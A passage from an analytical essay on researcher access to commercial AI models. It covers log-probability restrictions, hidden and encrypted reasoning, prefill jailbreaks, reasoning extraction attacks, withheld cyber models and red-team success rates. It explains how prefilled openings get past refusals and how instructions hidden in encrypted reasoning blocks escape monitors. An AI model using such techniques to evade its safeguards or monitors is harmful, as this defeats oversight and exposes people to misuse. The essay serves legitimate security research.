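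The feature did not last. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, customers report that it stopped working on Gemini 2.5 around October 24, apparently in 2025, and that they had seen no announcement. One had been trying to use it for almost a year and says access came and went. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a customer writes that requests to two preview models had worked until the day of the post but now returned an error.

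In August 2026, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether the missing support was a bug or a decision. J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Someone apparently on Google's staff replied that the newer models were working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models," but gave no reason.

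The evidence that these later restrictions continue the response to Carlini and colleagues is weak. Google advertised log-probabilities in 2025, which it probably wouldn't have done if it considered them dangerous in themselves. In its guides, OpenAI also rules out temperature and top-p, two settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, whenever a model is reasoning. That looks more like a general decision about reasoning models than a security fix. Security could still be part of the reason, since Carlini and colleagues had warned that temperature could leak scores too. Companies may also want to make it harder for competitors to train copies. Neither OpenAI nor Google mentions an attack in the statements discussed here.

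Either way, honest customers lost useful information. The customer who started the forum thread about GPT-5 had used log-probabilities to judge how far to trust the model's answers about a set of documents, and had to stop when they switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. The audits Finlayson and colleagues proposed are now impractical on the models where they would be most useful, since GPT-6 Astra returns no log-probabilities.

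### What researchers do with the access that remains

Some researchers have adapted to the restrictions by studying what log-probabilities reveal without logit bias. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a paper by Zhang, Rando and colleagues from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, shows how to extract a model's precision with only one API call. Carlini and Tramèr, who had worked on the 2024 attack, were co-authors.

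They wanted to know how precisely a company's computers store the model's logits. Suppose a computer can store only multiples of 0.25, and the vocabulary has just three tokens, with logits of 3.25, 2.50 and 1.00. The API would report log-probabilities of −0.456, −1.206 and −2.706. Adding 3.706 to each turns them all back into multiples of 0.25. With 20 values, a single number is very unlikely to do this by chance, so an outsider who finds one has learned the storage format. Real formats space their values less evenly, but the search works the same way.

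Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format for their logits, as did Google's Gemini 2.0, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a coarser 16-bit one. The format is a minor secret, but the finding will not go out of date as many attacks do, because it describes how particular models ran at a particular time.

A paper that claims an attack is practical today must meet a higher standard. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, which Finlayson also worked on, pointed to OpenAI's API to justify its attack on hidden prompts. The attacker needs the log-probabilities of several thousand chosen tokens at each step of the model's answer, and she can find each one by adjusting the logit bias. If a token needs a bias of 7 to become as likely as the top token, its log-probability is 7 lower. This method still works under OpenAI's March 2024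 rule because it doesn't require the API to report biased scores.

But the researchers ran their experiments on Llama models, where they could read the scores directly. Using 64 steps of the model's answer, they recovered 51% of hidden prompts word for word on Llama 2's chat version, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. They estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo would require about 4,600 scores per step, or nearly 300,000 in total. At the 3.7 queries per score that Carlini and colleagues needed without log-probabilities, recovering one prompt would take about 1.1 million queries. OpenAI's rules allowed this, but few attackers would send that many.

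It is also unclear who the attacker would be. A developer who calls OpenAI's API writes the instructions herself, so she has nothing to recover. A customer chatting with a shop's assistant might want to see the assistant's instructions, but the shop normally shows her only text and doesn't let her set a logit bias. The attack makes most sense where the company that runs the API adds a hidden prompt.

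*Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (October 2026) relies on log-probabilities more directly. Its jailbreak uses the probabilities of the model's likely next tokens throughout the answer. The researchers tested it mainly on open models, but they used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o to show its practical relevance and wrote that leading commercial services expose these probabilities to users.

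In October 2026, that was true of OpenAI's older models and some newer ones with reasoning turned off, but not of GPT-6 Astra or the newer Gemini models. The timing was partly bad luck, because OpenAI didn't announce GPT-4o's shutdown until October 14, when the experiments were probably already finished. But OpenAI's reasoning models had lacked log-probabilities for two years.

The results on the two OpenAI models are also weaker support than the claim suggests:

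| Model | Success on AdvBench requests | Success on HarmBench requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.2% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o | 18.7% | 15.5% |

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of standard refusals, so an evasive or useless answer could also count. They also had a GPT model rate how harmful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's answers averaged 1.21 on AdvBench and 2.39 on HarmBench. The attack beat a version of GCG on both models, but it already failed most of the time on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

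The attack is possible on open models without any API setting, because the attacker can read every probability on her own computer. But she has little need for it, since anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. The tests on commercial models were meant to show that the attack matters to someone without the weights, and that part of the argument stops holding as those models are retired.

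One defense of such work is that log-probabilities may return. Carlini and colleagues expected that companies would find it hard to hide scores completely, because customers want them and attackers can infer them in other ways. Google introduced log-probabilities in 2025, which fits the first reason, and Labunets and colleagues used the fine-tuning loss as a substitute, which fits the second. An attack that looks outdated in December 2026 could become practical again after a single API update. This is a good reason to keep studying attackers who can see a model's scores, but it would still be inaccurate to say that current products generally offer them.

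OpenAI's API will still offer log-probabilities after GPT-4o is retired. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model, as the replacement, and customers can turn off Luna's reasoning. A researcher could repeat the GPT-4o experiments with Luna in 2027. The results would apply to a small model with its reasoning turned off, and a separate experiment would be needed to test whether the same prompts work on the models OpenAI sells for the most demanding work.

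## Hidden reasoning and the removal of prefilled answers

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, without log-probabilities. It also hid most of what the model wrote, showing customers only a summary of its step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped prefilling, a feature that had let customers write the opening of Claude's answer. Both companies' decisions prevented some attacks on the newest models, but hiding the reasoning also gave attackers something new to steal.

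### Why companies hide the reasoning

OpenAI announced o1-preview on September 12, 2024, in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which gave user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring as reasons for hiding the model's chain of thought. OpenAI wanted to be able to read the reasoning for signs that, for example, the model was manipulating a user. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI decided not to train the reasoning to follow its content policies, and therefore did not want to show it to customers.

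The hidden reasoning may therefore contain material that the model would refuse to put in an answer. This is a good reason to keep the reasoning private, but it also makes the reasoning more attractive to attackers.

The competitive reason for hiding reasoning is to hinder distillation, because a competitor can learn more from each step of the reasoning than from the answer alone. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which other researchers trained a small open model on the output of GPT-5.4 mini. The small model scored 68.4% on a mathematics test when trained on answers alone, and 76.0% when reasoning was added. The researchers had trained another model to guess that reasoning from the answers and summaries, so hiding the real reasoning had only partly protected OpenAI.

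Anthropic at first let customers read Claude's reasoning, then changed its policy within three months. The dates come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February 24, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Customers can read the reasoning |
| May 22, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | A summary by default, with the full reasoning encrypted |
| February 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No prefilling |
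| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | No readable reasoning by default, and only a summary on request |
| September 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Earlier models cannot use its encrypted reasoning |
| November 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Encrypted reasoning works only in the account that produced it or a linked one |

Anthropic writes on its help page *Preserved thinking* that it encrypts its models' reasoning to prevent distillation. Panfilov and colleagues report that Google now returns encrypted reasoning too.

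### Writing the start of the model's answer

A language model chooses each token on the basis of everything that comes before it, including its own answer so far. With prefilling, the customer writes the first k tokens of the answer and the model continues from there:

P(next token | request, first k tokens of the answer)

A customer who wants a list in a particular data format can start the model's answer with the format's opening bracket. Anthropic's old guide, *Prefill Claude's response*, called this a "unique ability" and also recommended it for keeping Claude in character during role-play.

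Customers also used prefilling to get around unnecessary refusals, as Anthropic mentions in *Prompting best practices*, and attackers can use it to get around necessary ones. Safety training often teaches a model to begin its answer to a harmful request with a refusal. Even if a model does so 999 times out of 1,000, it will probably continue cooperatively when somebody else has already written a cooperative opening, because it has passed the point where it would usually refuse. GCG uses a great deal of computation to make a model likely to begin agreeably, while prefilling lets the attacker write that opening directly.

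According to a later version of the guide, also titled *Prefill Claude's response*, Anthropic did not offer prefilling with extended thinking, its name for visible step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic dropped prefilling altogether with Opus 4.6. It explains that newer models follow instructions well enough that "most use cases of prefill no longer require it," and doesn't mention attacks. It also left prefilling available on earlier models, which suggests that it did not consider the feature an urgent problem.

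Prefilling remained a realistic attack on some other models. When Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in July 2026, every Gemini model they tried still accepted prefilled answers, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

A company cannot withdraw prefilling from an open model, because whoever runs the model controls all the text it processes. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reported tests on 50 open models in the same month that Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The tests used 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 23 kinds of prefilled opening in five versions each. A request counted as a success if any of the 115 attempts produced an answer that two judging models both rated as seriously helpful.

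By that measure, nearly all of the large recent models failed on close to 100% of requests. Qwen3-Next Thinking did best, failing on 75%. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones. The figures depend partly on the number of attempts, but five tries with the best single kind of opening still succeeded on 74% to over 90% of requests for most of these models.

Struppek and colleagues justify their attacker by what anyone can do with downloaded weights, so their research did not depend on Anthropic's prefill feature and is as relevant after February 2026 as before. Their attacker is also more realistic than those in much of the work on tamper resistance, because prefilling requires no training data and hardly any skill. A safeguard like TAR, which was built to withstand retraining, could resist every training attack and still fail when someone types the first sentence of the answer.

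### DeepSeek-R1 as a substitute for closed models

In January 2025, four months after o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with public weights and visible reasoning. Unlike with o1-preview, outside researchers could read how the model reasoned about a harmful request, change that reasoning and see the effect on the answer.

R1 is a poor stand-in for closed models in studies of how well models refuse harmful requests. When Struppek and colleagues sent each request 115 times without any prefilling, an updated version of R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more often. R1's failures in a study may therefore reflect DeepSeek's safety training more than a weakness of reasoning models in general. The researchers also ran R1 with its weights compressed to four bits each, so they tested a slightly different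 model from the one DeepSeek trained. Closed services can also add filters that a downloaded model lacks.

Generic openings failed against some reasoning models, but openings tailored to the particular model worked. This finding may not apply to closed models, because outsiders usually can't see how a closed model begins its reasoning and so have less to imitate.

To test whether findings from open models apply to closed ones, researchers need readable reasoning from both. Earlier work on open models had found that a model's reasoning can contain harmful information even when its final answer is harmless. Panfilov and colleagues, who briefly had access to readable reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8, found the same in its response to a question about car theft. This one example shows that the problem exists in a closed model, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

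Other observations suggest that open models are an unreliable guide. Parts of GPT-5's reasoning were nearly illegible, with clipped phrases and missing words, and this seemed more common in OpenAI's models than in Claude or Gemini. Researchers who studied only readable reasoning might overestimate how useful GPT-5's would be to a monitor.

The summaries could also mislead. On one math competition problem, the summary described Opus 4.8 working methodically through the geometry. In the recovered reasoning, the model began by recognizing the problem and stating the correct answer before trying to solve it. A study of R1 could not have found this mismatch, because R1 shows its reasoning rather than a summary.

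An open model would be a better substitute for a closed model if it had learned from that model, as Vicuna learned from ChatGPT. When the researchers gave the open model Kimi K3 a short fragment of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning, Kimi K3's answers became more like Claude's in style, and in some cases almost identical. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it doesn't establish how Kimi K3 came to respond that way.

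### The encrypted blocks

A model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task, even when the company hides that reasoning from the customer. In many API conversations, the company stores nothing between messages, so the customer's software sends the whole conversation back each time. Companies therefore send the customer the reasoning as an encrypted block, which she can return but can't read or alter.

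The cryptographer Matthew Green noticed these blocks while setting up an AI agent and described them in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a May 2026 post on his blog, A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering. The API rejected any block he changed, but OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted unaltered blocks in other conversations and under other accounts, which suggested that each company used a single key for all its customers. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number under one account, and the number appeared in a new conversation under another. When he told a model to keep a secret, however, it mostly did so even after he moved the block.

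Green reported his findings to both companies. OpenAI called the report unreproducible. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green largely agreed with Anthropic but urged both companies to tie each block to a single account and conversation.

Three months later, Panfilov and colleagues published a much more serious result. Using ordinary API accounts, they had recovered readable reasoning from the encrypted blocks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They exploited the design choice that Green had noticed, without breaking the encryption. All three companies accepted blocks from other conversations and customers, and in many cases from other models. An attacker could therefore get a well-protected model's reasoning without overcoming that model's own safeguards.

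The researchers had no originals to compare with the recovered text. For most of the 120 programming problems, its length closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the API reported. The match makes large omissions unlikely but doesn't show that the wording is accurate.

### Secrets in published blocks

Developers often publish records of their agents' sessions, including the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and examined 315,320 blocks. They found 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys, and 367 pieces of personal information. Private information leaked from 0.3% of the blocks and 4.9% of the sessions. Some of it came from benchmarks that use invented people, but real users' sessions contained 62 API keys and 33 passwords.

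A developer who asks an agent to remove passwords from a record before she publishes it could add to the problem, because the model may list them in its hidden reasoning to work out what to delete. The visible text is then clean, but the hidden reasoning still contains the passwords. Of 704 private items recovered from real users' sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation.

The reasoning was encrypted to keep competitors out, but this also prevented the developer from checking her own data. If she had been able to read the reasoning, she could have seen the passwords and deleted them.

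The blocks also offered a new route for indirect prompt injection. The researchers showed that an attacker can hide a malicious instruction in a block within a shared session. If someone else continues the session, the model may treat the instruction as its own earlier reasoning, and a monitor that reads only the visible text cannot detect it.

Even the length of hidden reasoning can reveal information, and better encryption would not fix this. Green gave a model an eight-bit secret with instructions not to reveal it. The size of the reasoning blocks and the model's response time both differed depending on whether a bit was 0 or 1. A user can measure the response time in an ordinary chat window.

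### After the companies responded

Panfilov and colleagues told the companies about their attacks before publishing, and afterwards could no longer carry them out. They report that, as of August 2026, their main extraction results are no longer reproducible.

Anthropic tightened its rules further that autumn. *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that customers could get Claude to print its encrypted reasoning, though it does not name the August paper. Anthropic gives distillation as its main reason for the new rules and adds that tying blocks to an account helps protect private information in leaked transcripts. The rules also affect honest customers whose software edits earlier messages. They may now get an error, or the model may have to continue without its earlier reasoning, which can use many more tokens.

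The repair has limits, because a model has to read its earlier reasoning to use it. As Panfilov and colleagues point out, an attacker who can persuade the model to reveal the text doesn't need to defeat the encryption. Anthropic has added a second barrier. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* warns that the model may decline requests to reproduce its reasoning.

Fixing the flaw was clearly right, since strangers could have recovered passwords that were still in use. But the fix also left little that other researchers can check. Green's independent tests and Anthropic's acknowledgment are strong evidence that the flaw existed. The counts of leaked secrets are harder to verify, because a language model did the labeling and the researchers rightly deleted what they found. The observations about illegible reasoning and misleading summaries rest on a few published examples, and nobody outside the companies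 can now collect more in the same way.

More of the attack on logit bias can still be reproduced, because anyone can run its method on an open model whose width is public. A researcher could likewise build a small service around an open model and give it the same flawed encryption, but this would show only that the design is weak, not whether Opus 4.8's summaries were accurate. Checking the summaries would take Anthropic's cooperation, just as confirming the text extracted from GPT-2 took OpenAI's.

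Panfilov and colleagues suggest that companies consider eventually turning off encryption for older models, so that more people can examine how those models reason. This would also let researchers test findings from R1 on models that companies had sold. Companies would likely object that even an old model's reasoning could help a competitor train a new one.

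## Models withheld from the public and the researchers who cannot test them

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that most people could not use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. For example, it had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine.

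Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the Linux Foundation, ten large companies including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model. Researchers outside these organizations didn't have even black-box access, because they couldn't send the model prompts.

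### Restricted releases in 2026

OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity models in a similar way, and both companies released several such models over the year.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations |
| April 14 | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Security companies, other organizations and researchers vetted by OpenAI |
| June 9 | Claude Mythos 5 | A small group of vetted partners |
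| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved users |
| November 5 | GPT-6 Cyber | A small number of approved customers |
| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organizations vetted through Anthropic's verification programs |

By June 2, the first partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was giving access to about 150 more organizations. A week later it began selling Fable 5 to the public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but the Fable models have safeguards that block or limit their performance in risky areas. Since June, therefore, Anthropic has mainly withheld the version with fewer safeguards.

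The US government can also cut off access. On June 12, the White House issued a directive banning foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. It later restored Mythos 5 to some US organizations with the government's approval. An academic of any nationality who had started testing Fable 5 that week would have lost access within days.

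OpenAI bases access on identity checks. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) offered customers in the highest tiers a model that refuses fewer security requests. The company said it would use objective criteria rather than decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, which it considered neither practical nor appropriate. But Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest models. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber was open only to approved users. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) attributes the limits on GPT-6 Cyber to fears that it could make cyberattacks much worse in the wrong hands.

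On the day it announced GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI scheduled an older model, gpt-5.5-cyber-preview, for shutdown in February 2027. OpenAI names a specific replacement for each of the other language models on its list of upcoming shutdowns, but for this one it recommends the "most capable cyber model available to you." Two approved customers who follow that advice may end up with different models, so one may be unable to repeat a test the other publishes.

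Anthropic has since restricted access further. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable but argues that companies need to slow down enough to proceed safely. The pause applies to new models, so customers can still use Fable 5.2.

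### What verification offers a university group

Universities can apply to use Mythos. In August, Anthropic's verification program for security work covered only its Opus and Sonnet models, but Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* set out a plan to add Mythos. The expanded program opened on October 6 with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

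| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analyzing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, developing exploits | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, reviewed with the US government | 25 |

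An individual researcher can apply for Defense Access with a photo ID, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days. But a project studying how well Mythos writes exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) would need Red Team Access. For that tier, Anthropic lists the evidence it expects from in-house testing teams, security firms and government teams, but it has no separate category for academic laboratories. A university's own security team might qualify, but the university could then add only people on the team named in the application.

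The program also serves a different purpose from most of the research described so far, because it lets people use Claude to test other systems. Claude's cybersecurity safeguards interrupt approved users less often, but the program doesn't promise the weights, log-probabilities or readable reasoning they would want for testing Claude itself. The biology safeguards stay in place, although life scientists can apply to a separate program.

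The conditions of access may also be awkward for academic work. Anthropic normally requires approved users to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw their access at its sole discretion. A group that lost access halfway through a study would be unable to finish it, and other academics could check the partial results only if Anthropic approved them too.

### A red-team study using only text

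Outsiders can still learn a lot about a model through a standard API. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Claude models this way (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1), using 7,826 harmful requests. Franco works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin, but a university group with the same budget could have run the tests.

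The attacker saw only the text the models returned. An open model, modified so that it no longer refused anything, wrote the jailbreaks automatically. Five models from five companies then judged the answers, and Franco counted a success only when at least four rated the answer harmful.

All three models faced two kinds of attack. In tree search, the attacking model writes several versions of a request, reads the replies and refines the most promising ones. In the persuasion attack, it rewords each request once and gets no feedback. An empty reply can't be harmful, so Franco also calculated success rates for only the requests that received a non-empty reply.

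| Model | Tree search, all requests | Tree search, answered requests | Persuasion, all requests | Persuasion, answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Fable 5 | 5.0% | 9.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

The two rates are related in a simple way:

success rate = share of requests answered × success rate among answered requests

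Tree search succeeded on about 5.0% of all requests to Fable 5 (51.5% answered × 9.7% success among those answered) and about 8.5% of all requests to Opus 4.8 (about 84% × 10.1%). Fable 5 looked much safer mainly because it left more requests unanswered. When the models replied, tree search worked almost equally well on both. The difference in resistance to persuasion remained even among answered requests.

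Researchers cannot tell from the text alone why a reply was empty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that classifiers check the inputs and outputs of publicly released models and block prohibited cyber activity. A classifier may therefore have stopped a request before Fable 5 could answer it. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports another arrangement, in which Opus 4.8 handles risky requests sent to Fable 5. But attacks on cybersecurity topics succeeded 9.2% of the time on Opus 4.8 and only 0.3% on Fable 5. If Opus 4.8 had answered Fable 5's risky requests without further filtering, the rates should have been closer. Anthropic's staff could investigate by running the same requests with the safeguards turned off.

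Franco tested Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 some months apart and used a newer attacking model for the second round because the first attacker was no longer the strongest available. The model that scored attempts during the tree search also changed. Fable 5.1's poor result against persuasion could therefore reflect a weaker target, a better attacker or both.

Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have improved both kinds of attack about equally, but persuasion improved far more. This argument is not very convincing, because persuasion depends on a single attempt, so the attacking model's writing may matter more there than in tree search, where the model can learn from a poor first draft. Franco also notes that the success rate of tree-search attacks involving child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, which a better attacker would not explain. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle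 the question, but Franco had not done so.

Franco also ran out of credit and abandoned the Fable 5.1 test of a third kind of attack, which keeps rewriting one prompt in response to refusals. That attack had succeeded 7.7% of the time on Opus 4.8. By comparison, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the organizations using Mythos Preview.

### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can only try inputs learns little about the inputs she didn't try, and explanations based on outputs alone are often unreliable. With the weights, she can search for stronger attacks and fine-tune the model to reveal abilities hidden by its refusals. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see information such as training methods, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

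In Franco's tests, none of the tree-search or persuasion attacks got Fable 5 to comply with requests to write exploits. An outsider could conclude that Fable 5 lacks the ability, that it reliably refuses, or that a filter blocks the requests. The first explanation is unlikely, because Fable 5 belongs to the same class of models that Anthropic gives to security teams. The difference between the other two matters because an attacker who got past a filter might reach a model that would comply.

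*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to black-box testing. It argues that audits should require at least black-box access, because this provides concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. Auditors can easily repeat their queries, the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, and the risks are lower than with deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need deeper access, so it is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument. Franco's study could measure how often Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers but could not explain why persuasion worked so well.

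Some outsiders already have more access. British government testers worked with a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and could read the full reasoning of the Claude models they studied, though not GPT-5's. Anthropic gives models with reduced safeguards to cyber evaluators and some early partners.

A company can also compare both versions of the same model. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific work, and it attributes such gaps to Fable's safeguards. A university with access only to Fable could measure Fable's score, but not how much the safeguards had lowered it.

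### Why companies restrict access

Anthropic and OpenAI give misuse as their main reason for withholding these models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* quotes Anthropic's prediction that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. A restricted release gives defenders time to prepare. This is a strong reason to keep a model that writes exploits away from anonymous customers, but a weaker reason to deny vetted academics information about how its safeguards work.

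Copying is a separate concern, and Anthropic cites it as the reason for encrypting Claude's reasoning. According to LeoDex, Fable 5 passes requests about replicating AI models, among others, to Opus 4.8. The risk of theft is greatest when an outsider wants the weights themselves, because a leaked copy would give attackers permanent access. But auditors don't necessarily need their own copy. Casper and colleagues discuss letting them run white-box tests through a controlled interface or on the company's premises, under a legal agreement.

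### Legal protection and embedded evaluators

Another obstacle is that testing a model's safeguards requires sending requests that look like misuse, so the company may suspend the researcher's account or take legal action. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. They also wanted protection against account suspensions, for instance by having independent bodies such as universities vet researchers.

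The verification programs of 2026 provide only part of this. Anthropic now approves some people in advance for work that its filters would otherwise block, including bug bounty research, in which companies pay people for reporting flaws. But Anthropic does the vetting itself, its usage policy still applies in full, and it keeps the right to end a researcher's access. These programs also would not have given Franco log-probabilities. Franco's study was independent and carries a notice that Anthropic did not authorize it, so outsiders can do this work without the proposed protection, but others may decide not to risk their accounts.

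Embedded evaluators get far more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

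In *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) reports that a team of six independent researchers has company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their publications, but it can require them to remove certain information, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

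This arrangement addresses much of the criticism by Casper and colleagues, but it helps academic research less. METR can tell the public whether it found a safeguard convincing, but another group may be unable to repeat the test without the same access. Anthropic can remove some information, including details of the architecture, which security researchers often need to reproduce an attack. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, but the new access is too recent to have a track record.

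Anthropic is also working with the consulting company Accenture on embedded evaluation. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That should pay for more testing than a university could afford, but it also gives Accenture a business interest in keeping the partnership going. Amodei includes embedded evaluators among the requirements he proposes for future legislation, which could settle some of these questions.

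### Attackers that outsiders still cannot study

Franco's attacker has an API account and a recent open model to write her prompts. A criminal could realistically have both in 2026, so academics aren't only studying outdated attackers. Criminals can also use Fable, whereas most of them can't get an account with access to Mythos.

An attacker could get access to a model with reduced safeguards by stealing an approved account. Britain's cybersecurity agency has already reported that attackers use illegally resold access to commercial models, and an approved account would be worth more to them. Anthropic requires organizations with Defense Access to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 it will no longer allow long-lived keys. Outside researchers can judge whether these precautions are sensible, but they can't measure how much damage somebody could do with a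 stolen account unless Anthropic gives them a similar one.

Attackers may also reach the restricted models through the material the models read. When a security team asks Mythos to analyze malware, whoever wrote the malware could have planted instructions in the file. Mythos may have access to the team's systems and fewer safeguards than Fable. Academics can test whether Fable follows such instructions, but not whether Mythos's reduced safeguards make it more likely to follow them.

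Waiting for open models solves only part of this problem. If open models are 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, as Epoch AI estimates, and that gap also applies to withheld models, one comparable to Mythos Preview should have become downloadable around October or November 2026. Researchers could then study its abilities with full access to the weights, after a wait no longer than many papers take to be published. But they still would not have Anthropic's filters or the agents that its partners built around Mythos, and those partners would already have been using the model for half a year.

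Anthropic's pause could lengthen that delay if company staff and selected partners use a new model before the public can. The pause could also make academic studies of the public models easier to complete. Franco's comparison was weaker because both the target and the attacking model changed within a few months. If Fable 5.2 remains Anthropic's newest public model well into 2027, researchers will have time to run the same attacks against it and its predecessors, and other groups will have time to repeat them.

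## What practitioner surveys and counts of papers show

MetaMind, Llama and OpenAI's fine-tuning API each attracted security research soon after release, but these well-known products are too few to show what the whole field studies. Surveys of people who run AI systems give a broader picture of the access outsiders have, and counts of published papers show which attackers researchers chose to study.

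### Attacks on systems in use

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), including employees of Meta and Norton, compared academic research with what companies see. They concluded that real attackers mostly get past machine learning with simple tricks.

One of their examples is Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers. The first looks for bots and scripts, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behavior, such as posting very quickly. Only the fourth examines a post's content, and the classifiers that researchers usually attack are most useful there. A spammer has to get past all four layers. If Facebook blocks her, she usually can't tell which layer stopped her, and the same post may be deleted one day and trigger a CAPTCHA the next. An attack like the Boundary Attack, which needs about a million queries, would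 probably fail at the first layer.

Another example is the phishing detector that NIST also describes. In July 2022, it gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. In the 100 that the researchers picked out as possible evasions, attackers had altered the company's name in 25, blurred its logo in 23, cropped images in 20 and left the name out in 16. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove how anyone made a given page. The sample also excludes pages that fooled the detector completely, because their results would not have been uncertain.

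The researchers also searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. Apruzzese wrote in slides for a 2023 conference that the team had found no evidence in the database of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, since a company may not notice or report a successful attack.

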